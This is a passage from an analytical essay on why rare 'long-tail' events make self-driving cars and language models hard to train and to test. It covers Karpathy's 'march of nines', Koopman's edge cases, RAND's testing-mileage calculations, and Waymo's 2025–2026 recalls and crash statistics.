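| Harm per week | $22 | $22 million | $1.05 million |

The values assigned to the failures are invented, but the total would be calculated the same way with real ones. One injury accounts for 95% of the fleet's harm here, so halving traffic hold-ups would reduce the total by only about 2%. We can't tell much about harm from an average failure rate unless we also know which cases fail.

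The table also shows why it is unfair to compare one programmer with a whole fleet. A million programmers do about 20 times as much harm as the cars, because 10,000 bad results get past their tests every week. The programmers may well accept that, since 11 cents is a small price for a useful answer, but many of the bad results will harm other people.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made a similar point about software when he spoke to Patel in October 2025. He said some jobs have a large gap between demo and product, especially where failure is too serious. He recalled a perfect drive around Palo Alto in an early Waymo demo in about 2014. He called the decade of work since then a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years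 there. One failure in 2,000, as in the example above, is a success rate of 99.95%, a little past the third nine.

He thought this problem affects production code but not "vibe coding", in which people let a model write programs without much inspection. A mistake in production code could open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. In software, he said, "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be".

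Patel had suggested that a coding agent would also be hard to release if it had to go seven years without a mistake. He gave seven years, or 400,000 miles, as the average for a human driver, though the two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year. But he then strengthened Karpathy's case by pointing out that an agent writing code constantly would produce seven years' worth of output much sooner.

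If Karpathy is right, the reply that errors do less harm in text and code holds for a weekend project but not for a payroll system. Testing helps less than one might hope, because programmers mostly test for situations they have thought of, and the tail consists largely of situations they haven't. The model's tone also gives little warning of errors. *LLMs, anthropocentric thinking, accuracy, and self-driving* acknowledges that GPT-3 trained on a good fraction of all the writing posted online, but criticizes both chatbots and autonomous cars for acting on the most likely answer without signalling how sure they are.

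The two sides could agree that the tails in text and driving are equally bad. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an article on the website of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) use the same mathematical model for language and driving. In their model, common situations have two acceptable answers, the data show one of them at random, and this randomness obscures what the network could learn from rare situations. Reducing errors tenfold then takes 10,000 times as much data if the tail follows a power law with exponent 2, and ten billion times as much if the exponent is 1.25, which makes the tail heavier. They add that driving needs an error rate far below one in 10,000.

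If they are right, the equal work that Karpathy reports for each nine can't have consisted of collecting more of the same data. But their calculation allows the correct answers for the rare cases to be chosen at random, so it assumes that learning one rare case doesn't help the network with another. The company also uses the article to introduce its own workaround.

### Late, or never?

The first two replies are reasons language models might succeed where driverless cars failed, while the third is that the cars did not fail. Patel began his questions to Karpathy by describing progress from "cool demos" to thousands of cars driving themselves. On this view, rare events delayed driverless cars but did not stop them, so their history gives no reason to expect language models to stall.

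Christiano's lost bets show how easy it is to mistake a delay for a failure. In 2016 he bet at even odds that people in ten American cities would be able to hail a self-driving car by July 2023. The first service that might have counted opened in Phoenix in 2022, and the other nine cities didn't follow in time. Looking back, he thought he should have given the bet a 30–40% chance instead of 60%, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He wrote that the technology and regulation were mature enough for deployment, and that the exact timing depended on contingent events such as the pandemic.

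*Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* argues against this view, but it also contains some of the best evidence for it. Waymo began removing safety drivers from its cars in 2020, and its fleet grew from about 600 vehicles to 2,000 in five years. The essay quotes Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, as saying that the company's cars encounter situations a driver might meet once in a lifetime "pretty much every week, or maybe every month". To keep running under those conditions, Waymo's service must have some way of dealing with rare events.

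Driverless cars arrived partly with human help. When a Waymo car can't resolve a situation, it can stop and request help from a member of staff, who may pick a lane or draw a path for it. Like tests for a programmer, roughly, this turns a dangerous mistake into a delay, and so lowers *c* rather than *q*. It works only if the car detects that it needs help, and the Cruise robotaxi that hit the bus apparently did not. To the extent that driverless cars arrived because remote assistance made their failures less harmful, the third reply depends on the second.

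The essay also cites restrictions on which streets the cars may use, Cruise's closure in December 2024, and Waymo's fleet, which stayed small despite deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Its author asks why there aren't far more cars on the road if self-driving is solved. Karpathy explained the small fleet differently, saying the cars aren't yet economical. A company with working technology that costs too much would also keep its fleet small, so we can't judge from the fleet's size how well the cars handle rare events.

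Karpathy still thought that driverless cars were "nowhere near done". He said that Waymo had moved the driver to somewhere passengers can't see, though he admitted that he didn't know the specifics of its system. His standard was also demanding, since it required that people no longer need driving licences. In an interview that the essay quotes, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, preferred a simpler test, which is whether a car needs a human behind the wheel. Waymo's cars pass Dolgov's test within their operating limits but fail Karpathy's. The sceptics had predicted that progress would stall before cars could replace human drivers, and a service in parts of several cities is compatible with that prediction. The operating limits would have to keep widening to refute it.

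Patel was more optimistic about language models. He suggested that much of the time spent on driverless cars went into reliable perception and enough common sense to respond when somebody waves traffic down the road. Language models now come with such abilities "for free", so adapting one to a new line of work might be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much came for free, since the models still had many gaps, but he agreed that software is far easier to copy and change than anything physical.

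### Evidence that would separate the replies

If performance depends on coverage, a language model should get worse as a subject gets rarer in its training data, even where mistakes do no harm. It should do poorly with a programming language that has few public examples or a library released after its training, but do well with an old quirk that people have discussed at length.

The reply that errors do less harm in text and code leads to predictions about where people will use models, not about how accurate the models will be. If two tasks are equally rare in the training data, we would expect people to give a model the one whose results they can check and keep the other for themselves. We would also expect them to be slow to trust a model with familiar work if a single mistake could be disastrous.

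Neither reply implies that cars will improve, so both would hold even if progress stopped. The claim that rare events only delay driverless cars would fail in that case, because it implies that cars will go further and further between requests for help and that each new city will take less special engineering than the last. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* concedes that Waymo probably does need less special engineering for each new area, but doubts that the amount will ever become negligible.

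Four questions divide these views:

1. **How heavy is each tail?** The heavier the tail, the less a system gains from extra data.
2. **How far do the data cover it?** Patel's case for language models assumes that the web has recorded most of what people ask for. Chollet thinks that a changing world will always leave gaps.
3. **Does learning spread between rare cases?** Marcus says that it hardly does in neural networks. Zhou and colleagues showed that it can in a simple setting, if the network has a suitable design.
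4. **Do rare failures prevent use?** The answer depends on who can catch a mistake before it does harm, and it may differ as much between a weekend project and a payroll system as between software and cars.

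## Why rare road events are hard to learn and hard to test for

Rare road events create two problems for makers of self-driving cars. They have to correct a car's behaviour in situations they have hardly ever recorded, and they have to show that the car is safe even though fatal crashes are too rare to count in a reasonable time. Engineers have analysed both problems in some detail, and their mathematics is mostly sound. But it supports the sceptics' prediction of a stall only if the distribution of road events really has a heavy tail and learning one rare event helps little with others.

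### Driving, failing and fixing

In Koopman's original 2018 version of the two-roads example, the heavy-tailed road has 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing and fixing increases the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million, which Koopman called a ceiling.

The rate of surprises on this road falls very slowly, even if every repair is perfect. After *T* miles, it is e^(−*T*/100 billion) times its starting value, so halving it would take about 69 billion miles and cutting it tenfold about 230 billion. If some kinds of surprise were more common than others, the early repairs would reduce the rate more and the later ones less.

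*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives further reasons to distrust fixing failures as road testing reveals them. A repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers who rely on road testing alone should restart their count of safe miles after every change. Rare events also don't occur independently. On Halloween, for example, the whole fleet encounters pedestrians in costume on the same night, and many cars could fail before anyone has fixed the first failure.

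They also distinguish edge cases from "corner cases", which are combinations of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian all at once. A rare combination is an edge case only if it affects the system in a new way. The number of edge cases therefore depends on the car as well as the road. A car that can handle ice and glare together after training on each separately will have far fewer edge cases than one that needs examples of the combination.

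Koopman treated the heavy tail as a possibility and didn't claim to have measured it. His slide applying the idea to the real world had a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In 2026, he doubted that anyone would solve the training problem in the foreseeable future, but wrote only that the distribution of rare events "might be" too heavy.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

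In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving car would have to drive to show whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do, if its makers made no further changes to it.

If a car causes deaths at a rate of *F* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is

(1 − *F*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*Fn*).

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, testers need a run so long that a car with rate *F* would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*Fn*) to 0.05 gives *Fn* = ln 20, which is about 3, so

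*n* ≈ 3/*F*.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to provide good evidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

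Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for less serious events and for harder questions:

| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
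| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. The distances are long because chance variation hides small differences. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a car that was 20% safer about 99. Chance commonly moves a count of 99 up or down by about ten, so a gap of 25 is only just large enough to detect. If the car were 5% safer, the required distance would be 215 billion miles. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, less than the smallest figure in the table.

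The calculation of how much testing is needed does not depend on a heavy tail. A car with a single fault that killed someone every 100 million miles would need as much testing as a car with a million rarer faults that added up to the same rate. The calculation also covers only the testing needed to prove that a car is safe, and a car can be safe long before anyone has proved it. It is therefore a reason to be cautious about safety claims, but not to expect progress to stall.

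A larger fleet would shorten the wait. With 2,000 cars driving the same hours, the 275 million miles would take about seven and a half months, though the 11 billion would still take 26 years. But Koopman (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the record from earlier miles. He added that human crash rates vary so much with conditions that companies can choose a comparison that makes their cars look safer.

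The same formula applies to language models. Testers need about 30,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a coding model fails on fewer than one task in 10,000. Computers can run these tasks in parallel if the answers are easy to check. Testers need 300 million tasks without a failure to show that the model fails on fewer than one in 100 million. Language models are easier to test mainly where people will accept a much higher failure rate than they do from a car, and where a failed test hurts nobody.

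### Testing the dangerous moments

Testers can avoid most of those miles by simulating dangerous situations more often than they happen on the road, then correcting the results for the difference. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains this technique, called importance sampling, with the example of one car following another.

Suppose the car in front brakes violently in one scene out of a million, and nothing else can cause a crash. Testers could make it brake in one scene out of ten, which is 100,000 times as often as it really happens, and count each crash as 1/100,000 of a crash. If 10,000 scenes produced 50 crashes, the estimated rate would be one crash per 20 million scenes. Random testing would need about a billion scenes to produce as many crashes. These numbers are invented, but DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, reports that the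 technique gave tighter bounds than random sampling in tests with simulated cruise control and a simulated drone.

Longer and busier scenes are harder to test because each altered decision by another road user adds a correction factor. These factors multiply, so a few scenes can dominate the estimate. According to Liu and Feng, the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which limits most such methods to short scenes with few moving objects.

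In 2023, Feng and colleagues developed dense deep reinforcement learning to address this problem. It trains the surrounding vehicles in a simulation to make manoeuvres that endanger the car under test. Training concentrates on safety-critical moments because the others contain almost no information about how to make such manoeuvres. Liu and Feng, who both worked on the method, write that it "dramatically" reduced the variance of the estimates that guide the training. Reducing variance by a factor of 100 reduces the number of samples needed for a given precision by the same factor.

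Accelerated testing greatly reduces the testing needed to measure known dangers, but it does little to find unknown ones because it covers only what the simulator contains. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". In the braking example, no amount of oversampling would reveal that the car fails to recognise a person in a Halloween costume. And if violent braking were ten times as common as the testers assumed, their estimate of the crash rate would be ten times too low.

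### Why rare events barely train a network

Rarity also interferes with training. After each batch of examples, the training program estimates which changes to the neural network's internal numbers would improve its performance (this estimate is called the gradient) and makes a small change in that direction. If dangerous events make up one example in a million and a batch holds 1,000 examples, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no dangerous event but still change the network.

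Liu and Feng call the result the "curse of rarity". In their simplified setting, ordinary examples push the network in random directions that average out to zero, and only the dangerous examples, a share *p* of the data, push it consistently. Averaged over *n* examples, the useful push is proportional to *p* and the random scatter is proportional to 1/√*n*, so the useful push stands out only when *n* is larger than roughly 1/*p*². If the program could discard the random pushes, the scatter would shrink to √(*p*/*n*), and roughly 1/*p* examples would be enough. For an event that occurs in one in a million examples, this would reduce the number needed from roughly a trillion to roughly a million.

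Their theorem shows that leaving the ordinary examples out of the estimate doesn't change its average but reduces its variance by a factor of at least 1/*p*. They describe the variance as growing "exponentially" with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ *p*, so the variance is only ten times as large for an event ten times as rare.

The theorem assumes that an ordinary example changes the network's settings about as much as a dangerous one does. Liu and Feng say this is roughly true at the start of training, when the settings are random. The noise may fade later as the network gets ordinary driving right, but it would persist if ordinary driving stayed unpredictable because a driver could reasonably do several things.

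A further difficulty is that a car has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from as it gets safer. Liu and Feng suggest making better use of rare events, including near misses, because a network needs examples of successful escapes as well as crashes. Tesla has proposed finding such events by comparing what its software would have done with what the human driver did. Liu and Feng also suggest making dangerous situations less common, for instance with roadside sensors that help a car detect what is coming, although the extra data can slow its decisions.

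Liu and Feng also suggest improving generalisation, and in their 2024 version they name large language models as a promising source of it, despite the models' tendency to make things up. They note that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, so it must be possible to learn from few dangerous events. Both are engineers who regard rarity as the central problem, but they disagree with Marcus about whether neural networks might overcome it.

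### How much data a heavy tail would take

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend this kind of reasoning from a single rare event to a whole tail of rare events. In their model, the common situations, which have two acceptable answers, make up 90% of the examples. The other 10% are rare kinds of situations, each with one correct answer. The kind ranked *r* has probability *p* proportional to *r*^(−β), so a smaller β means a heavier tail.

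1. Over *T* training examples, a rare kind appears about *pT* times and pushes the network the same way each time. The signal is therefore proportional to *pT*.
2. The random answers to ordinary examples push the network back and forth. These pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as √*T*. If the input has *d* dimensions, only a fraction of about 1/√*d* of each push affects the rare kind, which makes the noise about √(*T*/*d*).
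3. The network learns the rare kind when the signal exceeds the noise, which requires *T* to be at least about 1/(*dp*²).
4. Suppose the network has learned every kind down to rank *r*. The remaining error ε is the total probability of all rarer kinds, which is proportional to *r*^(1−β). Since *p* is proportional to *r*^(−β), it is also proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)).
5. Substituting this into step 3 gives a data requirement proportional to 1/ε^(2β/(β−1)).

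The exponent 2β/(β−1) is 4 when β is 2 and 10 when β is 1.25, so cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data in the first case and ten billion times as much in the second.

Noise accounts for half of each exponent. If one clear example of a kind were enough to learn it, the requirement would grow as 1/*p*, and the same tenfold cut would take 100 times as much data at β = 2 and 100,000 times as much at β = 1.25. A heavy tail therefore requires a lot of data even for a perfect memoriser, but the training method makes the requirement far larger. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proved their result for a simple network with one hidden layer and conjecture that deep networks do worse.

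The result also depends on the answers for the rare kinds being arbitrary. If the network could learn 100 similarly rare kinds as one, *p* would be 100 times as large and the network would need 1/10,000 as much data. Generalisation has a larger effect here than in the two-roads example, where a repair that reached 100 kinds was worth only 100 times as many miles. The derivation shows how much data a heavy tail would require without generalisation, so it can't be evidence that neural networks fail to generalise.

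### Where the two values of β come from

The essay connects the model to real systems through the "Chinchilla law", which describes how a language model's errors fall as its training data grow. According to the essay, the error is proportional to *T*^(−α), with α below 0.1. In a companion essay published the same day, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out that β = 1.25 gives an α of exactly 0.1, which they call "the empirical ballpark".

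But the first essay describes β = 2 as a moderate tail "like natural language". The formula α = (β−1)/(2β) then gives an α of 0.25. Matching the α below 0.1 quoted for language models would require β to be below 1.25, which is a very heavy tail. Perhaps β isn't 2 for language, or something besides the tail slows language models down, or the quoted α is too low.

The α may be unreliable. Researchers usually measure a language model's loss, which reflects how well it predicts the next word, not how often it gives wrong answers. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and the unavoidable part is 2.0, the total has fallen by only a sixth, but the part a better model could remove has halved. Neither essay subtracts an unavoidable part, and a curve fitted to the total makes learning look slower than it is.

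The choice of β = 2 for language is also odd because the rank exponent in Zipf's law for words is close to 1. As β approaches 1, the data requirement in the formula grows without limit. The number of words that occur exactly *n* times does fall roughly as 1/*n*², and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua may have used this exponent by mistake, though they don't explain their choice. They could also defend it by citing the steeper slope other researchers have found among very infrequent words. Words may also be the wrong unit, because a request can be rare even if every word in it is common.

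The essays assume a heavy tail for driving without measuring β, so they give no basis for saying that driving has a heavier tail than language. Language also meets their model's other condition, since a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways. If the derivation shows that cars can't learn their tail by collecting data, it should show the same for chatbots. Any difference between the two would need another explanation, such as how much the training data cover or how far learning generalizes.

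Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument, because the essays criticise a rival strategy of training one network to drive and improving it mainly with more data. The companion essay also promotes Meteor, Mobileye's in-house tool. When the driving system fails, Meteor proposes a description of the failure, such as a motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic. It then retrieves similar clips from millions of hours of driving, or generates them, and checks whether the system fails on those too. If so, the clips become training data.

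This could work well only if training on some examples of a described failure also fixes that failure in examples Meteor never retrieved. The essay doesn't give error rates from before and after the training. It calls the long tail "enumerable", whereas Koopman considers the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes.

A company with a large fleet could use its own logs to investigate that disagreement. If a tail follows a power law, the number of different kinds of event encountered after *T* miles grows roughly as *T*^(1/β). Driving 100 times as many miles would then turn up 10 times as many kinds at β = 2 and about 40 times as many at β = 1.25. If there were few enough kinds to list, the count would eventually level off. As with the Good–Turing estimate, each kind would have to cover the same range of cases that one repair fixes.

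## What driverless cars met on public roads in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, filed five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The filings and related investigations are the best public record of how driverless cars handle unusual situations and whether fixing one failure prevents the next.

A recall of this kind rarely takes cars off the road, because Waymo owns the vehicles and usually sends them new software. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, US law requires a company to file a formal notice of a safety defect even when it has already fixed the problem. The notices go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, but the explanations of what went wrong come from Waymo.

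The record covers failures and leaves out the closed lanes and stopped school buses that the cars handled correctly. There must be many of those, since Waymo says it gives more than half a million rides a week (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026). We can therefore learn which failures happen and whether they recur, but rarely how often the cars fail.

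### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Traffic Technology Today reported that another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water on 4 April.

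Flooded roads are an uncommon but familiar hazard. The software recognised the danger but slowed the car when it should have stopped. Stopping for all standing water would make a car impractical in the rain, so the hard part is presumably judging which water is too deep. Waymo's training data may have contained few examples of deep water, but the filing doesn't cover this.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy, applied on the day of the flood, was to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it submitted the filing on 6 May. The interim remedy evidently did not always work, because Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month after its cars entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In November, Land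 Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) listed flooding among the conditions that driverless cars had recently handled badly in California, but it did not describe a case.

### Closed freeway lanes

Construction zones have caused Waymo more trouble than any other hazard. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more cars did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

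Those 13 entries happened on three days. Roadworks can affect much of a fleet at once, like Halloween in Koopman's example, because cars with the same software meet the same closure on the same night and make the same mistake. For estimating how often new kinds of trouble arise, it may be better to count the 13 entries as two or three events.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. A software update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

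Cars were entering closed lanes again by autumn. Waymo reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November in its next filing, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited in Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

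On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The agency said the latest entries had come after Waymo's corrective work. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The company told Potter that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents" (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). But on 19 November it filed another recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles according to AutoSpies, and it was still working on the remedy a day later.

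The June repair failed in at least some places, though it might still have helped. The spring entries span 38 days and the autumn ones 40, so the daily rate was about the same, but the number of freeway miles driven in each period isn't public. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. If its cars drove four times as far on freeways in the autumn, they entered closed lanes about a fifth as often per mile as in the spring.

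Roadworks aren't rare for human drivers, but they may have been scarce in Waymo's driverless experience, since its robotaxis began using California's freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Closures also differ in where the cones stand, which ramps are shut and what else is moving nearby. The repair didn't generalise to related cases if the autumn layouts were unlike the spring ones, but was a poor repair if they were similar. Waymo attributed the autumn entries to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That favours the first explanation but doesn't establish it.

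### Police directing traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, over a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies's description of the filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and crashed. A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably concerns the same event, though the day is redacted. According to that report, the crash happened in Austin at 8 mph, with no reported injuries, and the other car had entered the intersection at a police officer's direction.

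Officers and blocked views are both common, but the combination mattered because an order to stop still applies after the officer is out of sight, and the software apparently didn't treat it that way. Once engineers identify a fault like this, a fix could plausibly cover every officer and every kind of obstruction. Waymo finished distributing one on 6 November, too recently for anyone to know how well it works.

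On the same day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a rolling roadblock. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in this manoeuvre, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. They were doing so here to let a crew clear debris. According to Freedom Bunker, the California Highway Patrol said that several officers had to block the Waymo with their cruisers before it stayed behind them.

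A rolling roadblock is a better example than the other cases of the rare events the sceptics describe. Hogan had never heard of one when he moved to California, and the first one he met confused him, but he slowed down because it was clear that an officer swerving with the lights on didn't want to be passed. Marcus said neural networks lack this kind of generalisation. The software had what it needed to detect the patrol cars, but it still tried to pass them.

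According to Waymo's description to NHTSA, the June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The update that reached the last cars on 6 November concerned intersections. Neither repair, as described, would have covered patrol cars on an open freeway. Hogan expects the company to solve a million such social puzzles "recall by recall". If each recall fixed only one puzzle, Waymo would be on the heavy-tailed Road B and would never finish.

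### School buses and a child in the road

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

Waymo traced the school-bus fault to its software release of 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), though school buses weren't obviously missing from its training data. Its cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus and drove on.

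Waymo distributed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passings in the first months of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, although some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the new version.

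Driverless cars continued to pass stopped school buses in 2026, but one case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

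On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. The agency found that most of the Waymo school-bus incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

That majority shows that the repair was incomplete, but not that it was useless, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and nearly 51 weeks then passed before the query opened. Suppose NHTSA's count covered the whole of both periods and came to 100 incidents. If 60 came after the fix, the rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.2. If 90 did, it would have risen from 1.1 to 1.8. The rate would have stayed the same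 if about 85% came after the fix. That threshold would be somewhat lower if we left out school holidays and somewhat higher if we allowed for a growing fleet.

A Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, in what may have been a different kind of failure. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder.

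Children running out from behind parked cars are one of the first hazards that learner drivers hear about. NHTSA is investigating whether a driverless car that encountered this hazard should already have been more cautious, given the nearby school, the time of day and the other children around. Even if the car reacted quickly, a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

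### How far the repairs reached

Except perhaps for the rolling roadblock, Waymo's recalls concern a few kinds of event that most drivers already know, not the endless supply of new kinds that the sceptics predicted. Variety within each kind caused the trouble. Passing a stopped school bus looks like one kind of failure to a bystander, but a software release caused it in October and a remote assistant's answer caused it in January, so a software repair couldn't be expected to fix both.

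In several of these cases the car also detected the problem but responded to it wrongly. It stopped for the school bus, then drove on to get out of its way, and it detected the flood before entering the water. Training on more pictures of buses would do little to fix the first error. Changing how the software ranks competing aims might help a lot, and would affect many situations at once. But a change that broad can also introduce errors, as the similarly broad release of August 2025 did when it caused the school-bus fault.

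An older recall had a better outcome. NBC Washington reported that Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. Waymo had already updated its software when it recalled 1,212 vehicles. None of the five later recalls concerns such barriers, which suggests the repair lasted, though a few minor crashes might not have led to another recall.

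The repeated errors are evidence that a repair can cover fewer situations than its engineers expected. They are weaker evidence for the sceptics' claim about neural networks, because the filings don't show which errors came from a trained network and which came from rules that people wrote. If a hand-written rule sent a car between the cones, that error is little evidence about whether networks can learn "don't run into big things".

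### Crashes per mile

Crash statistics are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, despite the recalls. The most recent comparison, by Waymo itself, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
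| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |

Waymo's rates are based on about 3, 183 and 80 crashes. The intervals in the last column are calculated from those counts with the standard Poisson formula for chance variation in independent events. They leave out any error in the human rates, which is probably the larger uncertainty.

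Waymo based the human rates on police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same cities, on the types of street its cars use, and adjusted them for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for crashes with any injury, assuming that 32% of them go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo made no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

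A company's statistics about its own product deserve some suspicion, but insurance data offers some support for Waymo's. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Against drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo collaborated with the reinsurer Swiss Re on part of its research, according to Quartz (2026), so this work isn't fully independent either, though insurers have their own reasons to count claims accurately.

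The trend in the crash rate matters more to the long-tail argument than its level. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even as its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year because it had more cars on the road. Crash totals are easy to misread without mileage. For example, Land Line reported that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November. That partly reflects the size of its fleet, and the company has to report even slight contacts. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

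The comparison can't show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo puts deaths and serious injuries in a single category, which contains only about three of its crashes. Its cars have also driven slightly less than 275 million miles, the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to support such a claim even if it had caused no deaths.

The figures also don't help assess the freeway ban, because Waymo left freeways out of the rates for human drivers. A comparison based on city streets can't measure the risk to road workers when a car enters a closed lane at 65 mph.

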